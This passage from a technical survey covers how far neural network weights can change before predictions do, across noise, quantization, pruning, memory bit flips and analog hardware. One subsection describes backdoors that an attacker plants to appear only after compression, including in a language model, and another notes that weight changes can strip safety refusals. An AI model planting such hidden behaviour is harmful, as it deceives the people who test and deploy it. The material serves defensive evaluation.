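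Local volume may therefore be informative about generalization, but it can't replace a tolerable radius. In the million-axis example, shortening one half-axis from 1 to 0.01 divides the volume by 100, a negligible change on this scale, but it also divides the worst-case distance by 100. The average divergence can also obscure large changes on a few inputs. It would equal 0.01 if the outputs for 1% of inputs diverged by 1 and the rest didn't change.

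### Noise in sparse networks

Some tolerance to noise comes from the architecture rather than training. Li and Saad (2020), in *Large deviation analysis of function sensitivity in random deep neural networks*, studied very wide networks with random, untrained weights. They showed that three kinds of change have the same average effect as rotating each unit's weight vector by some angle: adding noise while keeping the vector's length fixed, deleting random connections and rescaling the rest, and replacing each weight with its sign times a constant. Deleting 10% of connections corresponds to a rotation of 18 degrees, and keeping only the signs corresponds to about 37 degrees.

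Li and Saad compared ReLU units with sign units, which output only +1 or −1. They measured the overlap between the original and changed networks, which is the average product of corresponding outputs and starts at 1. If every layer's weights turn by 37 degrees, their formulas give an overlap after three hidden layers of 0.66 for ReLU and 0.16 for sign units. Part of this difference comes from the measure itself, since two unrelated ReLU networks already have an overlap of about 0.32. The ReLU network still keeps about half of the overlap above that baseline, while the sign network, whose baseline is 0, keeps about a sixth.

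In *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026) tested trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units and only 1% of the possible connections into each layer. After every pass through the training data, they deleted a small fraction of the weakest connections and added the same number of new ones, either at random or with a rule that predicts useful connections from the existing ones.

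These networks have sparse weights, but their activations aren't necessarily sparse. A first-layer unit has about eight incoming connections on average, but it could be active for every image. The study therefore doesn't test whether inactive units enlarge the tolerable radius.

Sulyok and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the weights, with a standard deviation set as a multiple of the layer's average weight magnitude. The magnitudes fall off roughly exponentially, so a multiple of 1 is a relative perturbation of about 0.7. Accuracy dropped quickly on all four image datasets, but they didn't run the same test on a dense network, so it's unclear whether sparsity helped or hurt. In their results section, they report that the predictive rule tolerated noise better than random placement on every dataset, but in their discussion they say random placement tolerated it better.

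Their tests with deleted connections gave a clearer result. Deleting connections at random lowered accuracy gradually, to a minimum at about 80% deleted. When they deleted the largest weights first, accuracy reached that minimum after only a few percent. Deleting the smallest 80% lowered accuracy only slightly. Testing random deletions alone would have made these networks look much more robust than they are.

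Anyone running a worst-case test on a sparse network also has to specify whether the attacker can change missing connections. If so, the attacker can change about 74 times as many weights in this architecture. That larger test may be irrelevant if the hardware stores only the existing connections.

### Random noise in language models

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), Peng and colleagues tested the safety training of several open language models by changing their weights at random. They reported that the models kept refusing harmful requests under changes up to a certain size, beyond which their safety dropped sharply. A deliberately chosen change could cause the same drop at a much smaller size.

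Later work found that random noise can make a model better at some tasks. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added Gaussian noise to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They tried 1,000 random changes per model on three reasoning tasks and measured how often noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 improved accuracy by a given amount. The share of changes that helped rose with model size.

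Few of these changes improved performance on every task. Gan and Isola tested 500 random changes on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and chemistry. The changes that most improved one task tended to hurt others. The larger the model, the less accurately a change's rank on one task predicted its rank on another. A safety test that measures only one kind of task could therefore miss a drop in performance on other kinds.

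Noise with the same standard deviation can be a larger relative change in one model than in another. If a layer's typical weight is 0.02, noise of 0.005 is a 25% change, but if the typical weight is 0.05, it is a 10% change. So some of the trend with model size could come from differences in weight scale. The total change is also large. Across a billion weights, noise of 0.005 has a norm of about 158. By the linear estimate, a change of that norm in the worst direction would have about 32,000 times the typical effect of one in a random direction, but the estimate is unlikely to hold for a change that large.

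Picking the best of many random changes can also make luck look like improvement. If each of 1,000 noisy models had an independent 50% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, the luckiest would score about 61% without being any better. Gan and Isola guarded against this when they used noise as a training method, by picking the 50 best changes on one set of questions and then taking a majority vote among the resulting models on other questions. This mostly matched or beat standard training methods for models with up to 8 billion parameters, so luck doesn't explain all of the improvement, although voting can itself raise accuracy.

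It is less clear what the successful noise does. Gan and Isola propose that large models are surrounded by many specialized versions of themselves, though they attribute some of the gains to better formatting of answers rather than better reasoning. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) tests a simpler explanation. It leaves the weights unchanged and adds a random number to the model's score for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), keeping these numbers the same throughout an answer. This matched the gains from weight noise and sometimes exceeded them. The paper also argues that small weight changes act mainly by shifting these scores, although it doesn't rule out useful structure in the surrounding weights.

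Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, found that a learned shift in a model's internal values can also have a large effect. They added one vector per layer, the same for every input, and average accuracy across 17 tasks and 18 models rose from 62.0% to 74.6%. This was about the same as with LoRA, a common method that trains a small update to the weight matrices. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the vectors contained only about 40,000 numbers in total. The same kind of shift could presumably do harm, so a worst-case test should let the search change biases as well as weight matrices.

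### When accuracy survives but robustness doesn't

A weight change can leave every tested prediction intact and still make the network more vulnerable to small input changes. In the example network, we can subtract 0.5 from the second weights of units 1 and 2 and add 0.5 to the second weight of unit 3. This change has norm 0.87, within the first layer's tolerable radius of 1.0. The scores for $x=(1,0)$ stay at 1.4 and 0 because the second input is zero, but the distance from $x$ to the nearest input that produces a tie falls from 0.99 to 0.76. If we use 100 instead of 0.5, the scores for $x$ still don't change, but that distance falls to 0.007.

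A radius guarantees only the property it was calculated for, which here is that the label of one exact input stays the same. A guarantee for nearby inputs has to account for changes to the weights and the input together.

Yu, Wang and Gao (2022), in *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, found the same effect in two image classifiers, VGG19 and ResNet56, trained to withstand small changes to images. They changed each weight by up to a fixed percentage of its size and compared random with deliberately chosen changes. The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by adversarial accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

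| Network | Limit on each weight's change | Random changes | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | None made | 80% / 45% | 80% / 45% |
| VGG19 | 2% | 80% / 39% | 78% / 38% |
| VGG19 | 6% | 79% / 36% | 76% / 22% |
| VGG19 | 10% | 78% / 34% | 77% / 8% |
| ResNet56 | None made | 83% / 49% | 83% / 49% |
| ResNet56 | 2% | 83% / 48% | 84% / 39% |
| ResNet56 | 6% | 82% / 48% | 86% / 14% |
| ResNet56 | 10% | 81% / 46% | 87% / 1% |

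At the 10% limit, random and chosen changes to VGG19 give almost the same ordinary accuracy, but the chosen ones remove most of its robustness. Judged by ordinary accuracy alone, the chosen changes improve ResNet56. One likely reason is that training for robustness often lowers ordinary accuracy, and the weight change may have recovered some of it. Yu and colleagues measured adversarial accuracy by searching for images that fool the network, and a search can miss some, so the true values could be lower.

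Adding 32 layers to VGG19 made it more vulnerable to the chosen weight changes, while adding width made much less difference. With changes limited to 4%, adversarial accuracy fell from 44% to 19% in the deeper version, compared with 45% to 30% in the original.

Yu and colleagues describe VGG19 as approximately safe from these attacks at a limit of 2%, where the chosen changes did little more than the random ones. That conclusion is narrow, because changes within the same limit did serious damage in two of their other tests. When they aimed the weight changes at a single class, ordinary accuracy fell to 11% on that class and was 77% on the others. They also took 100 images on which their search had found no successful attack and chose a separate weight change for each. VGG19 still classified all 100 images correctly, but none was robust any longer.

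## Checking compression and hardware errors against the radius

In a worst-case test, we search for a harmful weight change. An engineer who compresses a network already knows the change, or at least its maximum size, and can compare its norm with the radius. Hardware errors are harder to assess because engineers may know how often weights change and by how much, but not which weights change.

If we know the altered weights and the inputs that matter, we can run the altered network on those inputs and check its predictions. Norms are more useful for comparing many compression settings, or for planning for errors that appear only once the hardware is running.

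### From a planned change to a norm

To quantize a weight with $b$ bits, we divide it by a step $s$, round to the nearest whole number, limit the result to the $2^b$ available values and multiply by $s$ again. A weight within the available range moves by at most $s/2$. If the errors are equally likely to fall anywhere between $-s/2$ and $s/2$, their average square is $s^2/12$. For $n$ weights, this gives

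$$\|\Delta\|_F\approx s\sqrt{n/12},\qquad \|\Delta\|_F\le \tfrac{s}{2}\sqrt n.$$

Rounding the weights of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with a step of 0.01 produces an error whose Frobenius norm is about 11.8 and can't exceed 20.5. If the typical weight has a magnitude of 0.02, the relative change is about 14%.

Weights outside the range that the quantized format can represent can push the error above the upper limit. With 4 bits, a step of 0.01 covers only −0.08 to 0.07, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.07. A thousand such weights would add an error of norm 13.6, which is larger than the expected norm of the rounding error from the other 16.8 million weights.

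Suppose we round every weight in the example network to the nearest multiple of 0.5. The second layer stays the same because its weights are all 0 or 1. In the first layer, 0.8 becomes 1 and 0.6 becomes 0.5, so the change has a Frobenius norm of 0.45. This is below the guaranteed radius of 0.7, so the label can't change. If we knew only the rounding step, we would have to allow for an error of 0.25 in all eight weights. That error has a norm of 0.71, so the guarantee would narrowly fail.

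The spectral norm of a rounding error is usually much smaller than its Frobenius norm. If the errors in the large matrix are independent, their spectral norm is about 0.37. If the matrix itself has random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, its spectral norm is about 2.56, so the relative change is again 14%. The layer-product method can certify a 14% change in every layer only if the network has at most five layers, however large the margin.

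For pruning, the norm of the change is the square root of the sum of the squares of the deleted weights. If the weights follow a Gaussian distribution, deleting the smallest 10% changes the layer by 2.3% of its norm, and deleting the smallest half changes it by 27%. Low-rank compression keeps only the directions a matrix stretches most, and the norm of the change is the square root of the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values (the amounts of stretch).

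The size of a rounding error depends on the range of the weights as well as the number of bits. A common method rounds a group of weights to evenly spaced values, with the step between them equal to the difference between the largest and smallest weights divided by $2^b-1$, where $b$ is the number of bits. With 4 bits and weights between −0.06 and 0.06, the step is 0.008. Adding one weight of 0.6 raises the step to 0.044 for the whole group. *Calibration and Transformation-Free Weight-Only LLMs Quantization via Dynamic Grouping* (2025) found that at 4 bits all the tested methods failed when one scale covered an entire matrix, while separate scales for small blocks worked much better.

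Rotating the weights before rounding can also help. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) explains that we can rotate a layer's weights and inputs together without changing its output. The rotation spreads one large weight over many coordinates. For a group of 128 weights like the one above, it could reduce the step from 0.044 to roughly 0.014. Rotating back doesn't change the norm of the error, so the whole reduction carries over to the original weights.

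### Errors of the same size can do different damage

For ordinary rounding, the relative norm can predict average performance well. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, studied perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. For small errors, they derived

$$\text{increase in perplexity}\approx\sum_l \alpha_l t_l^2,$$

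where $t_l$ is the relative Frobenius error in layer $l$ and $\alpha_l$ is a constant for that layer. Doubling every error therefore makes the increase about four times as large. The formula predicted perplexity well for Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, at 3 to 8 bits.

The derivation assumes that equal changes to different weights in a layer matter about equally. This fails if some inputs to the layer are much larger than others. If $\xi$ is the layer's input and $\Sigma$ is the average of $\xi\xi^\top$, the average squared error in the layer's output is

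$$\mathbb E\|\Delta\xi\|^2=\operatorname{tr}(\Delta\Sigma\Delta^\top),$$

an identity that *BARQ* (2026), a quantization method, uses to choose its rounded values. The result depends only on the Frobenius norm of $\Delta$ if the inputs are equally strong in every direction. Suppose instead that one of 4,096 uncorrelated inputs has an average square of 1,000 and the others have 1. A weight error of norm 1 gives a typical output error of 1.1 if we spread it evenly over the columns, but 31.6 if it all falls in the column for the large input.

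Some language models contain individual weights that matter this much. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set a few such weights, which earlier work had located, to zero in five models. They measured perplexity and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions on which guessing gives about 25%.

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
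|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinity | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinity | 80.8% → 25.1% |

The largest weight in OLMo-1B is 0.83, so deleting two weights makes a change with a norm of at most 1.2. The matrices that contain these weights have as many entries as a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Rounding one of these matrices with a step of 0.01 would produce an error about ten times as large. The deleted weights matter because they multiply unusually large hidden values. If such a value is 500, deleting a weight of 0.83 changes one output by 415.

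Size alone doesn't identify these weights. In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues deleted the two largest weights of the relevant type and saw almost no effect, even though the largest in Qwen2.5-1.5B was 1.20. They conclude that not every language model depends on a few weights. That may be true, but this test doesn't show it, because those models could have critical weights that aren't the largest.

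The pattern of an error can matter as much as its location. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) compares 3-bit rounding of a model's hidden values with Gaussian noise of the same size. On a test of copying patterns from earlier in the text, the model kept 0.1% of its accuracy after rounding and 68% with the noise. Randomizing only the signs of the rounding errors gave about the same result as the noise. This experiment altered hidden values instead of weights, but it shows why random noise can be a poor substitute for actual rounding errors.

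### A pruning test on ResNet18

Evans and Tanner compared actual changes in a prediction with their estimated radius. They used a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and prepared it so that pruning would change its behaviour. For the image discussed earlier, with a margin of 2.55 and an estimated Lipschitz constant $L$ of about 564, they deleted increasing shares of the smallest weights and recorded the margin. Pruning barely changed the estimate of $L$. The quantity $\sqrt2\,L\,\|\Delta\|$ estimates the most the margin could fall when the weights change by $\Delta$.

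| Weights pruned | Published norm of the change | Estimated limit on the fall in margin | Margin after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0020 | 1.61 | 2.55 |
| 11% | 0.0168 | 5.40 | 2.55 |
| 12% | 0.0135 | 10.76 | 2.55 |
| 16% | 0.0726 | 57.77 | 1.23 |
| 17% | 0.0914 | 72.87 | −2.83 |

At 10%, the estimated limit is below the margin, which suggests that the prediction is safe. At 11%, the estimated limit is above the margin, but the prediction doesn't change until 17%.

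The 11% row contains an error. Its listed norm gives $\sqrt2\times563.34\times0.0168\approx13.4$, not 5.40. The norm is also larger than the one at 12%, even though deleting more weights can't make the total change smaller. A norm of 0.0068 would fit both the formula and the trend, so one digit is probably wrong. Both 5.40 and 13.4 exceed the margin, so the row's conclusion doesn't change.

Because $L$ is only a local estimate, the calculation is a diagnostic and can't guarantee that predictions will stay the same. An unchanged prediction at 10% is consistent with the estimate, but it doesn't show that every other change of the same norm would also leave the prediction unchanged.

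The estimated radius is 0.0032, while the first recorded pruning that changes the class has a norm of 0.0914, about 29 times as large. Pruning tests only one direction of change, so this gap doesn't show how loose the estimate is. Still, pruning is much more harmful than a random change of the same norm. Because ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, the linear estimate implies that such a random change would typically move the margin by at most about 0.02, whereas pruning lowered it by 5.38.

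The threshold of about 10% also applies only to this image and this trained network. Evans and Tanner repeated the training several times and measured how often pruning produced the hidden behaviour on a larger set of images. At 10% pruning, the behaviour appeared on an average of 41% of the images, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. Some networks must therefore have shown it on almost all the images and others on very few. An engineer who relied on the one-image result could choose a pruning level that triggers the behaviour in another network.

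### Behaviour that appears only after compression

An attacker can prepare a network to behave normally at full precision but differently after compression. Evans and Tanner demonstrated this for rounding, pruning and low-rank compression. The table gives their average results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The last column is the share of specially marked images to which the network gave the attacker's chosen label. A value near 10% is normal because about a tenth of the images belong to that class anyway.

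| Compression | Ordinary accuracy | Marked images given the chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| All weights from 32 to 8 bits | 92.6% → 92.3% | 24% → 99.6% |
| 20% of weights deleted | 93.7% → 93.4% | 12% → 96% |
| Last layer from rank 10 to rank 8 | 93.7% → 93.3% | 10% → 98% |

Accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changes in any of these tests. Checking the radius for ordinary images wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a radius applies only to the inputs used to calculate it. A safety evaluation of the full-precision network doesn't cover the compressed version, so testers should examine the version people will use, on as wide a range of inputs as possible.

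For low-rank compression, Evans and Tanner give a formula that explains how two inputs can respond so differently. If the last layer has singular values $\sigma_i$ with output directions $u_i$ and input directions $v_i$, keeping the first $k$ lowers the margin by

$$\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i\,\big((e_t-e_p)^\top u_i\big)\,\big(v_i^\top h\big),$$

where $h$ is the layer's input and $p$ is the runner-up class. The runner-up overtakes the correct class if this sum exceeds the original margin. An input with no component along the discarded directions keeps exactly the same scores. Another input may depend heavily on them, although the weight change is the same for both.

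Using their linear approximation, Evans and Tanner also estimated that the relevant matrices in the language model Phi-2 could be reduced from their full rank of 2,560 to about 1,900 without changing the outputs on the validation examples they considered. Their bound based on the Lipschitz constant allowed a reduction only to about 2,100. Cutting a matrix to rank 1,900 discards its 660 smallest singular values, which changes it by at most 51% in relative Frobenius norm. For rank 2,100, the limit is 42%. The actual changes are smaller if the singular values differ much in size.

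Neither number is a safe rank for every version of Phi-2. In a version prepared to change its behaviour under compression, reducing one matrix in each of the 32 blocks to rank 2,000 lowered ordinary accuracy on a question-answering test from 87.5% to 55.0% and raised the rate of hidden behaviour from 14.0% to 99.5%. A comparison model that showed the behaviour even at full rank kept its ordinary accuracy of 91.0%. The result shows that the rank estimates may not carry over to another model or to changes in several layers. It doesn't directly refute them, because they were calculated for individual layers and this test changed 32 layers together.

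### Low-bit language models

Most users of a compressed language model care about its overall accuracy, which may stay about the same even when many individual outputs change. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports average accuracy on eight reasoning tasks for a family of small models. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 61.2% at 4 bits, 55.5% at 3 bits and 41.6% at 2 bits. Guessing would give about 35%. At 4 bits, this model scored nearly 14 percentage points higher than a model one-eighth its size, but at 2 bits the difference was only 1.5 points.

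Rounding does more harm to longer chains of reasoning. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that 4-bit rounding of Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, usually lowered its scores on reasoning tests by less than 4 points. Qwen3-4B lost much more on AIME25, a difficult mathematics exam, and 3-bit rounding made the losses worse. Accuracy on general tests changed less, so those tests alone would have understated the harm from compression.

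Rounding weights to 2 bits can severely reduce a model's accuracy. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B solved only 4.8% of the competition mathematics problems in MATH-500 after rounding with GPTQ, a widely used method that adjusts the weights not yet rounded to compensate for rounding errors. Training the model with rounding in place raised the score to 78.3%, still with 2-bit weights.

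*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas et al., 2026) examines how reasoning models fail at very low precision. A 2-bit version of Qwen3-8B solved 17.2% of MATH-500, and a 2-bit Qwen3-32B solved 65.0%. The models often got stuck in loops or ran out of space before finishing an answer. Loop detection and selective use of 16-bit precision raised the smaller model's score to 74.2%. Much of its ability had therefore survived the rounding, even though it rarely reached an answer without help.

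A radius based on a single prediction is hard to apply to a long answer, because each token is a separate prediction. If rounding changes each token with a probability of 0.1%, independently of the others, a 2,000-token answer stays the same only about 14% of the time. Accuracy may fall much less than this suggests, since many changes do no harm and a model can sometimes correct its own mistakes. But a radius that guarantees the whole answer stays the same has to be small enough for every token, including those with the smallest margins.

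### Memory errors

Rounding changes a weight by a limited amount, but a memory error can change it by far more. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) studies bfloat16, a common format that stores each number in 16 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. Flipping one digit bit changes a value by at most half its size, and flipping the sign bit changes it by twice its size. Flipping the highest exponent bit can turn 0.5 into about $1.7\times10^{38}$.

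Ko and colleagues injected random bit errors into both weights and hidden values, running 100 trials at each error rate. When one bit in a billion flipped, ResNet-50, an image classifier, was essentially unaffected, but Llama-3.1-8B fell to the level of guessing in every trial. Ko and colleagues suggest that attention and other parts of a transformer spread large errors. Model size may also explain some of the difference, because a model that stores and computes more numbers has more bit flips at the same error rate.

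The damage depended heavily on which type of bit flipped. In Llama-3.2-1B, errors in the sign and digit bits had little effect until about one in 100,000 flipped. When only the highest exponent bit could flip, an average of 1.5 flips per trial reduced accuracy to near guessing in 10 of 100 trials, and an average of 0.15 flips did so in one trial. Both results are consistent with each such flip having about a 7% chance of ruining the model's performance.

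These trials provide little evidence about errors in weights. The model has about 1 billion weights but computed about 156 billion hidden values in a trial, so more than 99% of the flips would have hit hidden values. An error in a hidden value affects the computation in progress, while an error in a stored weight can last longer, affecting every later input until someone reloads the weight.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) tested memory errors in the weights of a Phi language model. Average accuracy across 13 benchmarks was 63.97% with one random bit flipped and 61.92% with two flipped in the same weight. Averages like these can hide rare failures. If a ruined model loses 40 points, one more such failure in every 20 trials would account for the roughly 2-point difference.

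The norm of such an error is a poor predictor of whether the label changes. In the example network, for $x=(1,0)$, flipping the highest exponent bit of unit 3's first weight changes that weight from −0.6 to about $-2\times10^{38}$. Unit 3 was already off and stays off, so the scores don't change. No radius could certify this change, because another change of the same size would alter the label. For rare, large errors, the probability of a changed prediction is therefore more informative than the average norm.

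Memory with error correction repairs many flips before they reach the model, and it detects others that it can't repair. Ko and colleagues cite a 54-day Llama 3 training run on 16,384 graphics processors that was interrupted 72 times by uncorrectable memory errors. Their own method stores extra information about the range each number belongs to. If an error moves a number out of its range, the method replaces it with a typical value from that range, which limits the size of the error without recovering every bit. With this protection, Llama-3.2-1B kept its accuracy when one bit in a million was flipped.

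### Noise in analog hardware

Analog chips can store weights as electrical conductances and use currents to multiply them by inputs. This saves energy, but the conductances are never exactly right. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) models the programming error as Gaussian noise that depends on each weight and on the largest weight in its column. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2% of that maximum, and the maximum is four times the typical weight, the relative perturbation is about 8%. As with rounding, one very large weight can increase the error in many others in its column.

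Not all analog noise is a change in the weights. *ASSERT* (2026), which uses measurements from several physical chips, separates errors in the stored weights from errors in the computed output. If $\Delta$ is the weight error and the output noise moves the final scores by at most $\nu$, the basic rule becomes

$$\sqrt2\,\big(L\|\Delta\|+\nu\big)<m.$$

This assumes that $L$ is valid for the whole range of weight errors. Gaussian noise has no maximum, so engineers must choose limits that it will exceed only rarely, and the guarantee then holds with a stated probability. An error in programming the weights persists while the chip uses them, whereas some output noise changes with every computation. Repeating a test on one chip therefore samples this output noise but not the variation between chips.

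Language models can lose a lot of accuracy on analog hardware if they haven't been adapted to it. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 37.98% on a reasoning test under analog noise, nearly 30 points below the digital version. The noise included more than weight errors, so we can't derive a tolerable radius for the weights alone from this result.

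How a model generates text also affects its tolerance to noise. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, compared ordinary language models, which generate tokens one at a time without revising them, with diffusion language models, which fill in and refine a masked sequence over several rounds. In measurements with a cluster of 16 analog chips, the diffusion models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise as the ordinary ones.

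The evidence suggests that this happens because the diffusion models can delay committing to a token until they have more context. An ordinary model must build on an early mistake, so a small weight error that changes one token can affect everything that follows. Controlled tests ruled out another possible explanation, that the noise averages out over the rounds.

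## Training networks to tolerate larger weight changes

Better rounding and error correction make the weight change smaller, while training can produce a network that tolerates a larger one. Based on the formulas for the guaranteed radius, training could increase the radius by enlarging the margin or by shrinking the layer norms, so that later layers amplify errors less. It could also reduce the overlap between a layer's rows, which lowers the bound on the norms of its submatrices, or push inactive units further below zero, so that they stay inactive under larger changes. A more direct approach is to train for a low loss at perturbed weights.

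A larger margin is worth little if it comes from scaling up the last layer. If we multiply $W_2$ by $c$, the smallest last-layer change that produces a tie grows by the factor $c$, but so does the layer's norm:

$$\frac{c\,m}{\sqrt2\,\|h\|}\Big/\,c\,\|W_2\|_F=\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,\|h\|\,\|W_2\|_F}.$$

In the example network with $c=10$, the relative radius stays at 0.495 (0.99/2 before and 9.9/20 after), but the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, falls from 0.22 to less than 0.000001. Ordinary training therefore tends to produce this kind of growth. Shrinking every layer doesn't by itself increase relative tolerance either, because the margin shrinks along with the norms. A norm penalty increases relative tolerance only if the margin falls proportionally less than the product of the norms.

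### Training on perturbed weights

The simplest way to train for perturbed weights is to add random noise to them. The idea is old: Tsai and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Guozhong An, who concluded that noise during training improved performance on new data. At each step, we draw a random change $\Delta$, calculate the gradient of the loss $L$ at the changed weights and apply it to the original ones:

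$$w\leftarrow w-\alpha\,\nabla L(w+\Delta),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. This minimizes the average loss over random changes. For small Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\tau$, that average is roughly $L(w)+\tfrac{\tau^2}{2}\sum_i\lambda_i$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the curvatures of the loss in perpendicular directions.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a harmful change instead of a random one. It takes a step of length $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there and applies it to the original weights:

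$$\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|},\qquad w\leftarrow w-\alpha\,\nabla L(w+\epsilon).$$

The method uses a single gradient step to approximate the highest loss within distance $\rho$ of the current weights. Each update needs two gradient calculations, so training takes about twice as much computation as usual.

Average-case and worst-case training can favour different networks. Suppose two networks each have 1,000 weights. Network A's loss has curvature 100 in one direction and none in the others, while network B's has curvature 1 in every direction. On average, a random weight change raises A's loss by a tenth as much as B's, so noise injection would favour A. The worst change of the same size raises A's loss by 100 times as much as B's, so an exact worst-case method would favour B.

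SAM can also miss inactive units. If only the first layer of the example network may change and $\rho$ is 0.5, SAM's step lowers units 1 and 2 by 0.35 each, and the margin falls to 0.69. The step doesn't change units 3 and 4 because their derivatives are zero. It would be the same if unit 3 were at −0.001 instead of −0.6, even though a tiny weight change could then switch the unit on, and random noise would do so about half the time.

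Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, is for networks that must withstand altered inputs. For each batch, the method changes the inputs $x$ to $x'$ to raise the loss, within an attacker's limit. It then changes the weights by $v$ to raise the loss on $x'$ further, limiting the change in each layer to a fixed fraction of that layer's norm. The update is

$$w\leftarrow w-\alpha\,\nabla L(w+v;\,x'),\qquad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\,\|w_l\|.$$

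Wu and colleagues limit the perturbation relative to the size of each layer's weights, so unlike with SAM's fixed $\rho$, rescaling a whole layer doesn't make the perturbation easier or harder to tolerate. They perturb the weights mainly so that robustness to altered inputs carries over to new images, whereas SAM does so mainly to improve ordinary accuracy on new data. Success at either goal doesn't tell us how far the weights can change before the predictions do.

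### Training against a known rounding error

If we know how the weights will change, we can train against that change alone. Quantization-aware training runs the network with rounded weights $Q(w)$ but keeps the unrounded weights $w$ for the updates. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, which would block all learning, so the usual method treats it as 1:

$$w\leftarrow w-\alpha\,\nabla L\big(Q(w)\big).$$

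With a rounding step of 0.5, for example, the network stores a weight of 0.2 but uses 0. If a larger weight would lower the loss, training updates raise the stored value until it passes 0.25, and the network then uses 0.5.

This minimizes the loss at one point, $Q(w)$, and not over a neighbourhood. The benefit can be very large, as with the 2-bit version of Qwen3-4B described earlier. But a low loss at $Q(w)$ is weak evidence that the loss would stay low under analog noise, tampering, or even a different rounding grid.

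### Training on a bound

Tsai and colleagues avoid the search for a harmful change by putting their row-sum bound into the loss. For an input $x$ with correct class $y$, they minimize

$$\ell_{\text{cls}}+\lambda\max_{y'\ne y}\eta^{y'y}(x)+\mu\sum_k\big(R_k+C_k\big).$$

Here $\ell_{\text{cls}}$ is the cross-entropy, and $\eta^{y'y}$ bounds how far the gap between classes $y$ and $y'$ can shrink if each weight changes by at most $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$. $R_k$ and $C_k$ are the largest row sum and column sum of absolute weights in layer $k$. Tsai and colleagues added these sums because their bound on the error for new data grows with the product of the sums.

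They prove that a permitted weight change can raise the cross-entropy by at most the largest $\eta$. With $\lambda=1$, the sum of the first two terms would therefore be an upper bound on the cross-entropy after any permitted change. If each weight in both layers of the example network may change by up to 0.01, the original cross-entropy is 0.220 and $\eta$ is 0.068, so the cross-entropy after the change can't exceed 0.289. The best setting in their main experiment had $\lambda=0.0125$, which balances accuracy against tolerance but doesn't provide this guarantee.

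That experiment used MNIST and a network with layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 units, trained with $\epsilon_{\text{train}}=0.01$. The test was a 200-step gradient search for harmful weight changes. When each weight could change by 0.005, accuracy was 50.2% with the new loss and 19.0% with ordinary training. This comparison probably understates the improvement, because the new loss also kept the weights closer to zero, making the same change larger relative to the weights.

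The results for larger changes are harder to interpret. Accuracy with the new loss was 39.9% at a limit of 0.008 and 39.6% at 0.02. Such a small drop is unlikely in a network that loses half its accuracy by 0.005. The search for the most damaging weight change may have run out of steps or reached a region where the gradients were close to zero, in which case the true worst-case accuracy is lower.

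Tsai and colleagues also trained a network on the harmful weight changes found by the search. Its accuracy was between 10% and 14%, close to guessing, at every size of weight change, even 0.001. They conclude that this approach is ineffective. However, SAM and adversarial weight perturbation also train on harmful weight changes and produce accurate networks, so the failure may come from the strength of the attack or the training settings.

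They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with several values of $\lambda$. The table gives the network's accuracy after a search that could change each weight by the stated amount. All rows except the first use $\mu=0.0001$.

| $\lambda$ | No change | 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 58.7% | 13.1% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| 0.0004 | 51.1% | 33.9% | 23.2% | 11.6% |
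| 0.00045 | 47.3% | 36.8% | 27.8% | 16.5% |
| 0.0005 | 42.7% | 38.7% | 30.2% | 11.5% |
| 0.00055 | 42.8% | 32.9% | 25.3% | 17.1% |
| 0.0006 | 38.2% | 30.2% | 24.6% | 17.6% |

The network that best tolerates weight changes at 0.001 is 16 points less accurate than the standard network when the weights are unchanged, and at 0.0025 it does worse than every other network trained with the new loss. None of these networks does much better than guessing at 0.0025, even though the training loss used a limit four times as large. Training with a given $\epsilon$ therefore doesn't guarantee that the network will tolerate weight changes of that size.

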